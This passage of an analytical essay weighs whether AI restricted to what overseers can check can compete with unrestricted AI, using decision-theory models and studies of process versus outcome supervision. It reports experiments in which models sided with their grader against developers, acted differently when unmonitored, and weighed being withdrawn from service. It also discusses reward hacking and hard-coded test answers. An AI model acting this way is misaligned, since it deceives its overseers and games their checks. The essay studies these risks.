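If long-range predictions do transfer, people could ask for them too, but to benefit they would have to know that the answers were right. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Somebody trains a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts later positions very accurately. Anyone can check those predictions against the sky. Suppose someone then asks the network for the weight of Neptune and it answers 100 kilograms.

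Christiano would call the weight accessible only if the network's answer is correct, or at least gives real evidence about the weight. One reader objected that this doesn't help much, because without some guarantee, people can't tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. The reader added that agents who trust such answers anyway, and whose goals happen to transfer correctly, would gain an advantage. So a careful overseer could lose to a reckless system even when both had the same predictions, because the overseer would wait until it had grounds to trust them.

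### Needing one quantity or any quantity

To help people flourish, an AI system seems to need access to one particular quantity, which is how well things are going for people, whereas a dangerous system can pursue anything that benefits from accumulating influence. Christiano calls this the key asymmetry, because "danger just requires anything to be accessible".

If there are N possible long-term goals, and each independently has a chance q of being accessible, then

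chance that human flourishing is accessible = q

chance that at least one goal is accessible = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

If each of 200 possible goals has a 1% chance, the chance is 1% for flourishing but about 87% for at least one of the 200. These invented numbers illustrate why the asymmetry seems so powerful.

However, the goals are probably not independent. If predictions over 50 years don't transfer at all, then no goal that depends on them is accessible. Suppose there is a 50% chance of this, and that otherwise the figures above apply. Then the chance that at least one goal is accessible falls from 87% to about 43%. That is still far higher than the chance that flourishing is accessible, which falls to 0.5%.

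An accessible goal, such as the number of paperclips in the world in 2080, also does no harm unless a capable system pursues it, which may never happen. Developers might build such a system deliberately, or training might produce one by accident. Christiano left open how likely either is and how bad the result would be.

Strategy-stealing would also reduce the asymmetry. If people can settle for flexible influence, they don't need a measure of flourishing yet. They need to know which resources are valuable and who really controls them, as does a paperclip-maximizing AI. But the AI can still use whatever it has learned directly in its planning, while people have to get the information out of an AI system and find some reason to believe it.

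Another reader of Christiano's essay doubted that accessibility was the main problem. We often suppose that people could work out what they want if they thought for long enough, which assumes that human reasoning transfers well to much longer periods. The reader expected AI reasoning to transfer well too. In that case, the danger comes mainly from AI systems that reason well but pursue the wrong goal, which is the ordinary alignment problem.

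### Whether training produces long-term goals

The argument is much stronger if systems trained on short tasks come to pursue goals that extend beyond those tasks. Researchers describe training in terms of episodes, and Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. An episode might be one attempt to fix a bug, or many pieces of work that developers score together.

Training can't directly teach a system to care about what happens after its last reward, since no reward depends on those events. But a long-term goal could still arise. A system rewarded for collecting coins might learn to pursue coins in general, including coins in later episodes. If training never makes it choose between coins now and coins later, this goal doesn't reduce its reward. If choosing later coins would reduce its reward, a system that understood its training could take the present coins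 anyway, so that further training doesn't change its goal.

*Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect the opposite. A system that seeks reward only to serve a long-term goal needs extra machinery to check whether seeking reward is still the best way to serve that goal. During training it always is, so the machinery never changes what the system does and might atrophy, leaving a system that seeks reward for its own sake. Redwood Research presents this as something one might expect, not as a finding.

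The length of an episode also matters. An AI that treats its entire deployment as one episode can pursue a long plan without caring about anything beyond that episode. So even if Redwood Research is right about atrophy, a firm that scored its AI on year-long projects might get a system that uses hidden facts about goodwill and alliances to plan at least a year ahead.

A good test of Christiano's argument would be to train a model on short tasks without giving it any long-term goal, then offer it a choice between more reward now and more influence over later episodes. The model would need to believe that nobody was scoring the choice. The argument would gain support if the model chose later influence more often as training went on, and lose support if it consistently took the immediate reward. Two experiments from 2026 test parts of the argument.

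In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether reinforcement learning makes models pursue what they think earns reward from their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. They took checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task, while the company's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

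| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint depended far more on its beliefs about the grader. In 14 coding evaluations where the conflict was over style, such as single or double quotation marks, the checkpoints also sided with the grader more often, on average, as training progressed. Their response to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little or not at all.

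These findings show that training on measured results can produce a model that pursues the measurement against its developers' wishes, but not that the goal extends beyond the episode. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other objective. A model whose only goal is its next grade would behave the same way, and would give as little weight to next year as the A/B-test company does.

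In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) began by training Kimi K2.6, an openly available language model, to have the long-term goal of maximizing its total help to all users over time. They used 11,298 synthetic documents and 718 example tasks. The training also taught the model to value its own continued operation as a means to that goal. It taught the model how oversight works, but never showed it behaving differently when watched.

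They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for doing the task well and following company policy. In one environment the model sold subscriptions, and the policy required it to push the expensive plan even though the free one always suited the customer. A file showed the model whether anyone was monitoring the session. Every training session was monitored, so a model that followed the policy only when watched received the same reward as one that always followed it.

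The researchers measured how much more often the model followed the policy when it was monitored. In the sales environment, this gap grew from 10 percentage points before reinforcement learning to 95 afterwards. In two other environments, it grew from 1 point to 61 and from 18 to 43. Even before this training, the model's written reasoning sometimes weighed the harm of overcharging a charity against the risk that someone would withdraw the model from service and later visitors would lose its help.

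This closely matches what Christiano described. Whether a reviewer is present doesn't affect which plan suits the customer, but that fact became useful to the model once it had a goal that extended to future customers. However, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues had implanted that goal. Models that went through the same reinforcement learning without the implanted traits mostly showed no such effect, so the researchers conclude that reinforcement learning alone wasn't responsible. The three environments are also variations on a single conflict, and most of the evidence comes from one model.

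The experiments support the claim that training can strengthen a model's pursuit of measured reward, and can preserve and amplify behaviour that serves a long-term goal. Neither shows a long-term goal arising from short-term rewards. Christiano's answer to the A/B-test problem depends on that happening, unless someone deliberately supplies the goal.

### Reasoning through a proxy

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, reviewed Christiano's essay and thought the competitive problem might be permanent. Safe designs use accessible information as a proxy for what people want. The proxy in debate is what would convince a human judge, and in imitation-based amplification it is what a human would come up with after thinking about the problem for a certain time.

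Kosoy argued that pursuing an aim through a proxy worsens performance even if nobody exploits the difference between the two. A paperclip maximizer uses everything it knows to reason about how to make paperclips, whereas an AI built by imitation can reason about how to achieve human goals only through what a human would think of. An employer would have a similar handicap if he had to hire the candidate his late father would have chosen, rather than the one he thought would do the job best. He couldn't use anything he knew about the candidates that his father would never have noticed.

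Kosoy understood Christiano to believe that a method for unlocking inaccessible information would solve the competitiveness problem. She thought safety and performance probably trade off inherently, so any such method would either open a new line of attack or add a new performance penalty. She didn't prove this or estimate the size of the penalty, which could be small enough to ignore in most markets. Christiano's toy experiments with amplification can't settle this, because the overseer could break down every problem in them.

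She herself hoped for a period in which people deploy aligned superhuman AI systems and nobody deploys unaligned AI powerful enough to transform the world. People could use that time to set up a defence system. Aligned systems would then not have to match unaligned ones indefinitely, if somebody could keep the unaligned ones out of use for long enough.

### Other reasons why people can't copy an AI's strategy

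Getting hold of the hidden facts wouldn't be enough if strategy-stealing fails for other reasons. Christiano listed eleven ways in which it could fail and concluded that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough that we can basically act as if it were. The failure that worried him most was that people might be unable to align AI at all. Several of the others would remain even if people could see everything their AI systems knew:

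- An AI that doesn't need humans alive can threaten them with an engineered plague, and an AI that exists to serve them can't copy the threat.
- A minority with 1% of the world's power can threaten to destroy it unless everyone agrees to an even split. The majority has no matching threat.
- People spend most of their resources on things other than the distant future. If an AI with 1% of resources invests all of them in long-term influence, and humans invest a tenth of their 99%, the AI makes about 9% of the total investment.

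Christiano thought that large majorities have options besides copying, such as taxing savers or stopping a minority from doing something harmful.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, accepted most of the list but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought the assumption was more or less totally false in this setting and not worth spending time on. He argued that unaligned AI can cause wars, pandemics and food shortages that hurt humans much more than AI. Humans also argue among themselves, obey laws and taboos, and lack a coherent idea of what they want. Their AI systems may also be less capable because people have made them cautious. In a readers' poll on Christiano's essay, Byrnes gave a 20% probability to the claim that strategy-stealing is a good enough approximation. The median of the 23 answers was 28%, though the respondents were self-selected.

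Byrnes (2022) argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that good artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs with abilities as broad as a human's, would often fail to defend the world against bad ones. His reasons were that attack can be easier than defence, that people may not trust the good systems enough to let them act, and that defenders may lack resources. An overseer who could verify everything its AI knew might trust it more, but attackers would still have the advantage wherever attack was easier.

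The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in a talk whether good values could compete even after people had solved alignment. He worried that agents who care about beauty or preventing suffering might lose to "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake. Full access to the facts wouldn't remove that disadvantage, because agents with good values would still spend resources on things other than competing.

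## How much uncheckable knowledge is worth

Neither Christiano nor Kosoy quantifies how much a system loses if it can act only on knowledge that its overseer can check. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers a way to calculate this loss. It measures the value of information by how much it improves someone's choices.

### The value of information

A weather forecast is worth something to a walker only if it might change whether she takes an umbrella. In symbols, let s be the state of the world, a an action, u(a, s) the worth of that action in that state, and x the evidence. Without the evidence, she has to choose the one action with the best average worth. With it, she can choose a different action for each x:

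worth without evidence = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)

worth with evidence = Σₓ P(x) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | x) u(a, s).

The value of the information is the second quantity minus the first. It can't be negative, because she can always ignore x and do what she would have done anyway. It is zero if the same action is best whatever x turns out to be.

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points out that Hosiasson had made a similar argument in 1931, as had Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note. The result assumes that the agent uses the evidence well, but *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that people can misinterpret an AI's recommendations or give them too much or too little weight.

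The statistician David Blackwell compared whole sources of evidence. A source σ′ is a garbling of another source σ if someone who had σ could produce σ′ by adding noise, as when a photocopier blurs a photograph. In symbols, σ′ = Kσ, where K is a table of probabilities that turns each result of σ into a result of σ′. Blackwell's theorem, which *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out, implies that everyone does at least as well on average with σ as with a garbling of it, whatever they believe beforehand and whatever they want. Conversely, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves that if σ′ isn't a garbling of σ, then σ′ is the better source for some decision.

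If an overseer sees only a blurred version of what an AI sees, a system that can use all of the AI's evidence will do at least as well in every decision as one limited to what the overseer sees. But if the overseer also knows something the AI doesn't, such as what a customer said over lunch, neither has the better evidence for every decision.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found this pattern when comparing image-recognition models with human judgement. Every model captured at least 20% of the total available information value that the human decisions had left unused. The human decisions also contained useful information that the models lacked. The 20% doesn't measure uncheckable knowledge, though, since people can fail to use information they could have checked.

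### When other people respond

These results concern someone who chooses alone and whose knowledge doesn't affect the outcome they face, such as a walker who has read the weather forecast. In business, a rival may change its plans because of what a firm knows.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of two manufacturers of the same product. If they choose their output at the same time, they earn equal profits. If one chooses first and the other sees that choice, the second earns less. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output, and production costs nothing. When they choose together, each makes 4 units and earns 16. When one leads, it makes 6 units, the follower's best response is to make 3, and they earn 18 and 9. The follower earns 7 less because it sees the leader's choice. Ignoring the information wouldn't help, because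 the leader has already committed to 6.

The leader chose 6 because it knew the follower would be watching. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) cites a 1991 result by Neyman that information cannot hurt a player if the other players don't know she has it. An AI's uncheckable knowledge may be hidden from rivals as well as from its overseer, in which case it keeps its value. But rivals can respond without knowing exactly what the AI knows. A bank can refuse to trade with a customer it suspects of having a much better forecasting system.

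Knowledge can also be valuable to its owner without being valuable to anyone else. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) imagined people who trade claims to next year's corn. Each person will have 200 units if the year is good and 80 if it is bad. Before anyone knows which it will be, a claim that pays one unit only in a good year costs 0.3, and a claim that pays one unit only in a bad year costs 0.5. Someone who secretly learns that the year will be good can sell his 80 bad-year claims for 40 and buy 133 more good-year claims. He ends up with 333 units instead of 200, but the total amount of corn is the same, so other people lose what he gains. If everyone had learned the news at once, prices would have adjusted and everyone would have kept their 200 units.

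Public news can even make people worse off. Hirshleifer showed that people who dislike risk and start with different holdings would pay to stop anyone announcing the news before they trade, because once everyone knows which claims are worthless, they can no longer share the risk by trading. He also noted that public information has social value when people can use it to produce more, for instance by redirecting their investments.

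The competitive pressure to use uncheckable knowledge can be much greater than the benefit to society. A firm whose AI is good at winning trades can outgrow a more cautious firm without producing anything extra. If every firm then adopts such an AI, they may all end up roughly where they started, but none can give it up without falling behind.

### A wholesaler's choice of supplier

The figures in this example are invented. Every week a food wholesaler chooses between two suppliers. The usual supplier earns it £1,000. A new supplier is equally likely to earn it £3,000 or lose it £2,000. The wholesaler's AI system knows which will happen, but the system's overseer doesn't.

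In units of £1,000, the new supplier is worth 0.5 on average, so an overseer who can't check anything stays with the usual supplier and earns 1. An unrestricted AI chooses the new supplier when it is worth 3 and the usual one otherwise, so it averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The AI's knowledge is therefore worth 2 − 1 = 1 per decision.

Now suppose the overseer can check a share v of the AI's claims, at an average cost of c per decision, and stays with the usual supplier whenever it can't check. The restricted system then earns 2 on a share v of decisions and 1 on the rest, less the cost of checking:

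average for the restricted system = 2v + (1 − v) − c = 1 + v − c.

If v is 0.8 and c is 0.1, this comes to 1.7. The restricted system falls short of the unrestricted one by 0.3, of which 0.2 comes from good offers it turns down and 0.1 from the cost of checking. The overseer only needs to check when the AI recommends the new supplier, which happens half the time, so a cost of 0.1 per decision works out to £200 per check.

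Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a theoretical model of what makes checking expensive. The cost of checking a task is

cost to verify = w × t / S,

where w is the expert's wage, t is how long a mistake takes to come to light, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. A task counts as verifiable if this cost is below the budget for checking it. Take an expert with an hourly wage of £60 and an experience of 2. If a mistake comes to light after 3 hours, checking costs £90. If it takes 300 hours, checking costs £9,000, even if the expert spends little of that time working, because she remains responsible for the outcome until the truth emerges. With a budget of £500, only the first task is verifiable.

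In this model, more computing power makes AI work cheaper but doesn't make human experts more experienced. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check. Automation may also reduce experts' experience (S), because they gain it by doing routine work that AI takes over. If their experience halves and their wages stay the same, the cost of checking doubles. Better monitoring tools and practice on simulated cases would lower that cost.

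### A system that sometimes misleads

So far the AI has always told the truth. Suppose instead that it misleads the wholesaler in a share q of decisions, and that each time this costs L. For example, it might recommend a supplier whose food makes customers ill. An unrestricted system then earns 2 with probability 1 − q and −L with probability q. This beats the usual supplier, which earns 1, only if

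2(1 − q) − qL > 1, which means q < 1/(2 + L).

If L is 2, the wholesaler gains from trusting the AI as long as it misleads less than 25% of the time. If L is 100, the limit is about 1%.

An overseer who can check some claims has less reason to trust an unrestricted system. If checks catch every misleading claim, the restricted system still earns 1 + v − c, and the limit becomes q < (1 − v + c)/(2 + L). With v at 0.8 and c at 0.1:

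| Loss when the AI misleads (L) | Limit on q if the alternative is no checking | Limit on q if the alternative is checking 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Better checking therefore raises both what the restricted system earns and how reliable the unrestricted system must be before anyone should prefer it.

A stricter limit is also harder to show that an AI meets. A system that misled a quarter of the time would have only about a 4% chance of passing 11 tests in a row. To rule out a 1% rate with similar confidence, the wholesaler would need about 300 tests without a failure. Even then, it would learn little about a system that could recognise a test.

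Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, study the same trade-off between an agent's knowledge and its aims. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal chance. If she always opens it, she averages 2. Her adviser Bob can look into a different box, which tells him one value that hers doesn't contain. If Bob shared her aims, his decisions would earn her about 2.33. But half the time he values opening the box 4 more than she does, and half the time 3 less, so his decisions earn her about 1.92. Bob's knowledge adds 0.33 to her average, but his different aims subtract 0.42, so Alice should decide for herself.

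Herrmann and colleagues prove that someone willing to hand over every possible decision needs an agent whose beliefs she trusts completely and whose values almost exactly match her own. Handing over one type of decision requires much less. The wholesaler could let an AI that misleads 5% of the time choose stationery, where L might be 2, but not shellfish.

They also point out that a more capable agent may have access to better opportunities. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but Alice can open any of three boxes, while Bob can open those three and two better ones. Alice averages 0.67 per box and Bob averages 1.9. Similarly, an unrestricted trading system could accept offers that expire before an overseer can read them. Both systems in the wholesaler example face the same choices, so that example may understate the advantage of acting without approval.

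### Losses that fall on other people

The wholesaler may not bear the whole cost of a bad recommendation. Suppose L is 100, but the wholesaler loses only 5 and its customers lose the other 95. The wholesaler gains from trusting the AI as long as q is below 1/(2 + 5), or about 14%. The limit is still about 1% if we count everyone's losses. When q is between these limits, the wholesaler does better with the unrestricted system, but the total loss exceeds the wholesaler's gain.

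At a q of 5%, for instance, the wholesaler earns an average of 1.65 per decision, 0.65 more than it would earn with the usual supplier. Its customers lose an average of 4.75. Telling the wholesaler how often the AI misleads wouldn't change its decision, because it is already judging its own interests correctly.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar result for firms whose AI exposes them to security breaches. A firm counts only its own expected loss, p × L, where p is the chance of a breach and L is here the firm's own loss. The total expected loss is (1 + e) × p × L, where e is the harm to outsiders for each unit of harm to the firm. In the wholesaler's case, e would be 19. Whenever e is above zero, firms deploy at least as much capable AI as would be best for society, and usually more. Catalini and colleagues likewise conclude that deploying unverified AI can become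 rational for a firm because others bear much of the risk. Laws that make firms pay for the harm they cause would bring the two limits closer.

Making a firm pay for its own losses may not be enough if a failure would also ruin its competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence. If π is the chance that deployment goes safely, I is the investment and D is the damage that a catastrophe does to each developer, then the leader will deploy if the prize is worth more than

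(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

But a catastrophe harms both developers, so the leader should deploy only if the prize is worth more than (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π to the two together. If I is 10, D is 100 and π is 90%, the leader deploys for any prize above 22, although it should wait for one above 33, because it counts all of its own loss but none of the other developer's.

### Small advantages that compound

A difference of 0.3 per decision could become important if firms reinvest what they earn. Suppose each unit of profit increases a firm's capital by 1%. If we leave out misleading advice for now, a firm with the unrestricted system grows by 2% a period, one that checks 80% of claims grows by 1.7%, and one that can't check anything grows by 1%. After 100 periods, the unrestricted firm is (1.02/1.017)¹⁰⁰ = 1.34 times as large as the firm that checks 80%, and 2.68 times as large as the one that can't check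 anything.

These figures assume that the difference in growth rates lasts for all 100 periods. If the overseer learns to check everything at no cost after 20 periods, the unrestricted firm stays 1.06 times as large as the 80% checker from then on. Christiano worried that AI systems would always find new actions that their overseers couldn't yet explain, but even a permanent delay needn't make the lead keep growing, as a lower growth rate would. If the restricted firm follows the same path as the unrestricted one, but always ten periods later, the unrestricted firm stays 1.22 times as large.

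Losses compound as well. On this scale, a loss of 100 wipes out the firm's entire capital. If the AI misleads in 0.5% of decisions and the firm bears the full loss, an unrestricted firm has about a 61% chance of surviving 100 periods. Unrestricted firms that survive grow to 7.2 times their original size, compared with 5.4 times for firms that checked 80% of claims. But the average for unrestricted firms is only 4.4 times once failures are included, so checking is better on average, even though it looks worse when only surviving firms are compared.

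If the unrestricted firm bears only 5 of the 100 in damage, each misleading recommendation costs it 5% of its capital. It would take five such recommendations in 100 periods for it to fall behind the firm that checks. At a rate of 0.5%, this almost never happens, so unrestricted firms nearly always win while their customers bear most of the damage.

### What the result depends on

The unrestricted system's average advantage to its owner, compared with a restricted system whose checks catch every misleading claim, is

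(1 − v) + c − q(2 + Lₒ),

where Lₒ is the part of the loss that the owner bears. With v at 0.8, c at 0.1 and q at 0.5%, the advantage is −0.21 if the owner bears the full loss of 100, and about +0.27 if the owner bears only 5. In this example, who pays for the damage determines which system the owner should choose.

The formula treats all claims as equally valuable, and much of the result depends on this assumption. Suppose the AI's knowledge is worth 10 in the decisions that the overseer can't check and 1 in the others. If the AI never misleads, the unrestricted system averages 3.8 and the restricted one averages 1.7, so the difference grows from 0.3 to 2.1. If the uncheckable claims are worth only 0.1 each, the difference shrinks to 0.12. We therefore can't tell much about competitiveness from the number of claims an overseer can check unless we also know how much the others are worth.

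Researchers can compare a checkable design with an unrestricted one on the same task to estimate how much performance and money the checkable one gives up. Estimating q is much harder. The formula uses a single rate for all claims, but a system's good record on checkable claims doesn't show how often it misleads on the rest, as with Ramanujan's intuitions.

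## What it costs to reward only steps an overseer approves

Researchers have compared process-based supervision, in which an overseer approves each step, with training on results, mostly on mathematics problems or small artificial tasks. Ought, a research organisation that built the AI research assistant Elicit, made a broader case for process-based supervision in 2022.

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* places machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers divide a task into parts that people understand and supervise the reasoning in each part. At the other end is end-to-end training, in which developers adjust the whole system at once to improve its final results. Most systems fall in between. For example, an AI that advises a business could learn from the returns its decisions earned, or it could imitate decisions that looked good in advance to a supervisor who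 examined them with AI tools. An intermediate design would use a forecast of long-term returns to choose among decisions that look about equally good to the supervisor.

People already sometimes trust a good process before seeing any results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

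Ought argued that process-based systems would do better on long tasks, where results arrive too late to train on. Developers can quickly find out which videos keep people watching, but would have to wait decades to learn a vaccine's long-term effects. If so, a rival that optimizes for outcomes has little advantage on long tasks. But its developers could train it on short tasks and hope its skill transfers to long ones, as Christiano thought it might. Ought's claim therefore depends on such transfer being unreliable, or at least less effective than careful reasoning in small steps.

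### The pressure to train end to end

Ought accepted that developers can almost always improve a system on any single measure by training it end to end. They might begin with separate parts that each have a clear role, then adjust them all together to raise an overall score. The parts soon lose their separate meanings, and nobody can interpret one without the rest. End-to-end systems had already replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language processing.

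Ought hoped that process-based systems could also sustain themselves. One part of such a system would propose changes, and another would evaluate them and reject any that improved results but left a component without a clear role. Ought admitted that this was a narrower form of stability, since it protects only individual systems and needs a fairly sharp line between components with a clear role and those without one.

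A reader of the post asked why a system's maintainers would build in such an evaluator when they would face strong pressure to optimize for the final result. The reader also thought process-based systems might win because firms can reuse their parts. For example, a robotic arm could use one custom network that turns camera images directly into movements, or combine a general vision network with a general movement network. Suppose a custom network costs £3 million for each type of robot, while the two general networks cost £12 million in total and £100,000 to adapt to each type. For 20 types of robot, the custom networks cost £60 million and the modular design costs £14 million.

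The reader expected this saving only while training costs more than running the systems. And reuse doesn't guarantee that an overseer can follow the reasoning. Modularity makes the boundaries between components easier to inspect, but not necessarily the components themselves. The vision network, for example, has a clear role, but its makers may have trained it entirely on results, so it can still contain knowledge that nobody can check.

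Another reader doubted that process-based systems would stay easier to understand as they grew. The failures of a system with thousands of lines of hand-written code may be harder to predict than those of a network trained for one known outcome. On this view, developers should spend their limited human supervision on specifying the outcome better.

### Feedback on steps and results in mathematics

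*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of training using a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of word problems for schoolchildren. At the time, language models still made many mistakes in primary-school arithmetic.

One version of the model learned from results. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those that reached the right answer, then repeated the process. The other learned to imitate complete solutions that people had written. The researchers counted wrong answers, and human judges then looked for mistakes in the solutions that reached the right answer. In some tests, a reward model, a second model trained to predict whether a solution is correct, helped choose among 96 attempts. In the others, the system gave its most common answer.

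| Training | Wrong answer | Wrong step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| On results | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| On results, with a reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| On human solutions, with a reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Both kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but the model trained on results more often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and then correctly worked out that he uses 12 in two days. The human judges often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

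Learning from human solutions didn't reduce accuracy, but it required much more human work. People had to supply hundreds of tokens (short pieces of text) for each problem, compared with one to four for the final answer alone.

Uesato and colleagues also found that a reward model trained only on final answers had learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the correctness of the final answer only 77% of the time. They suspected that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they trained the results-based system to score highly on this reward model, its rate of faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, without any human labels on steps.

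This gives hope that training on results will produce reasoning people can check, but Uesato and colleagues thought mathematics was unusually favourable because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates customers into reporting that they are satisfied. They also pointed out that developers can train a system to design computer chips by measuring each chip's size and power consumption, while judging the steps would take detailed expertise in chip design. They generally advised training on results where a reliable and complete measure exists, and on the steps elsewhere.

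*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a study at OpenAI, used harder problems and a stronger model, GPT-4. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as good, bad or ambiguous. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether solutions reached the right answer. They then used each reward model to pick the best of many solutions to the same problem.

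The step-trained model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems. It beat the results-trained model regardless of how many solutions they chose from, and its lead grew as they chose from more. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the results-trained model and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

The two training sets weren't directly comparable, because the results-trained model had about ten times as much data and the step labels concentrated on wrong solutions that looked convincing. So the researchers also trained smaller models on identical solutions, labelled by the large step-trained model instead of by people. Feedback on steps again worked better, at every amount of data they tested.

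One explanation is that step feedback locates the mistake. If a ten-step solution reaches the wrong answer, any of the ten steps could be responsible, and a label on the first bad step shows where the solution went wrong. However, Lightman and colleagues didn't use either kind of feedback to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their experiment showed which reward model was better at choosing among finished solutions, not which kind of training would produce the more capable system.

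### Why DeepSeek trained on results

By January 2025, developers had a prominent example of successful training without step-by-step approval. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check the result. According to a later version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the program compared answers with known solutions or ran the model's code. The model also earned reward for using the required format, but nobody scored its reasoning step by step.

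DeepSeek then made a second model, R1, because R1-Zero's writing was hard to read and mixed languages (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). On reasoning tasks, R1 performed about as well as a version of OpenAI's o1, then one of the leading models.

DeepSeek tried scoring steps early in the project, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) explains why it stopped. The developers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also found that using a model to score the steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", which is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. They would also have had to retrain the scoring model repeatedly to keep it up to date.

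DeepSeek trained a leading system without step-by-step approval, which it found expensive and unreliable to provide. Its experience doesn't show how well the system would have done with better step labels. When DeepSeek broadened the training beyond reasoning tasks, it did use a neural network's estimate of what people would prefer, because no program could check those results.

Other developers kept the step scores but found a cheaper way to produce them. *MM-PRM* (2025) explains that human labels are slow and costly, especially when the labellers need expert knowledge. Some newer methods therefore have a model complete the solution many times from a given step, then score the step by the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75.

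These scores are given to individual steps but are based on results, so an obscure step that leads to right answers scores well even if no human can see why it works. This may be the best way to train a system to do mathematics, but it no longer limits the system to steps that an overseer understands.

Someone could check the final answer in all these experiments, so they are evidence about cases like the particle accelerator but much weaker evidence about cases like the computer network. School mathematics also contains few good steps that an expert can't understand, so a system restricted to understandable steps was unlikely to lose much. The experiments could not test how much such a system loses on actions like Christiano's X, which work for reasons the overseer can't discover.

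### Removing the incentive to plan around the overseer

Approving each step isn't enough if training still adds up the rewards for the whole task. A system can then take an early step that looks harmless because it makes a later reward easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposed a way to prevent this. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, meaning that the training is short-sighted while the overseer looks ahead.

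Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action in proportion to its return, which includes the rewards for later steps. MONA keeps the reward for the current step, rₜ, and replaces the later ones with an overseer's forecast:

rₜ + Aₜ,

where Aₜ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The system takes an action.
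2. The overseer scores its immediate merits and its likely usefulness later, without using what the action actually led to.
3. Training strengthens or weakens the action according to that score alone.
4. The system takes its next action, and the reward for that action has no effect on the score of the previous one.

Suppose a system writes tests for a computer program and then writes the program. It can write easy tests or thorough ones, and both sets are correct and earn 0.1. The program then earns 1 for passing all the easy tests, but only 0.6 if it faces the thorough ones. Without discounting, ordinary training credits the easy tests with 1.1 and the thorough tests with 0.7, so the system learns to write easy tests. MONA credits both with 0.1, which removes the reason to prefer easy tests. If the overseer adds 0.05 for tests that look more useful, training favours the thorough ones.

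Farquhar and colleagues argue that a system won't learn a multi-step trick, even one it could work out, if the overseer gives its early steps no extra reward. So the overseer doesn't have to notice that easy tests are a trick.

The system still has an incentive to influence the score it is about to receive. It may learn to make a bad action look good, and MONA doesn't prevent one-step tricks. In the programming task, the system could write code that recognises the expected tests and prints the expected answers. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate. A long email might be a reasonable step for a weak system, but too large for one that could do serious damage with a single message. MONA also can't stop a system from pursuing a long plan for some reason other than the reward.

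### How far approval can exceed imitation

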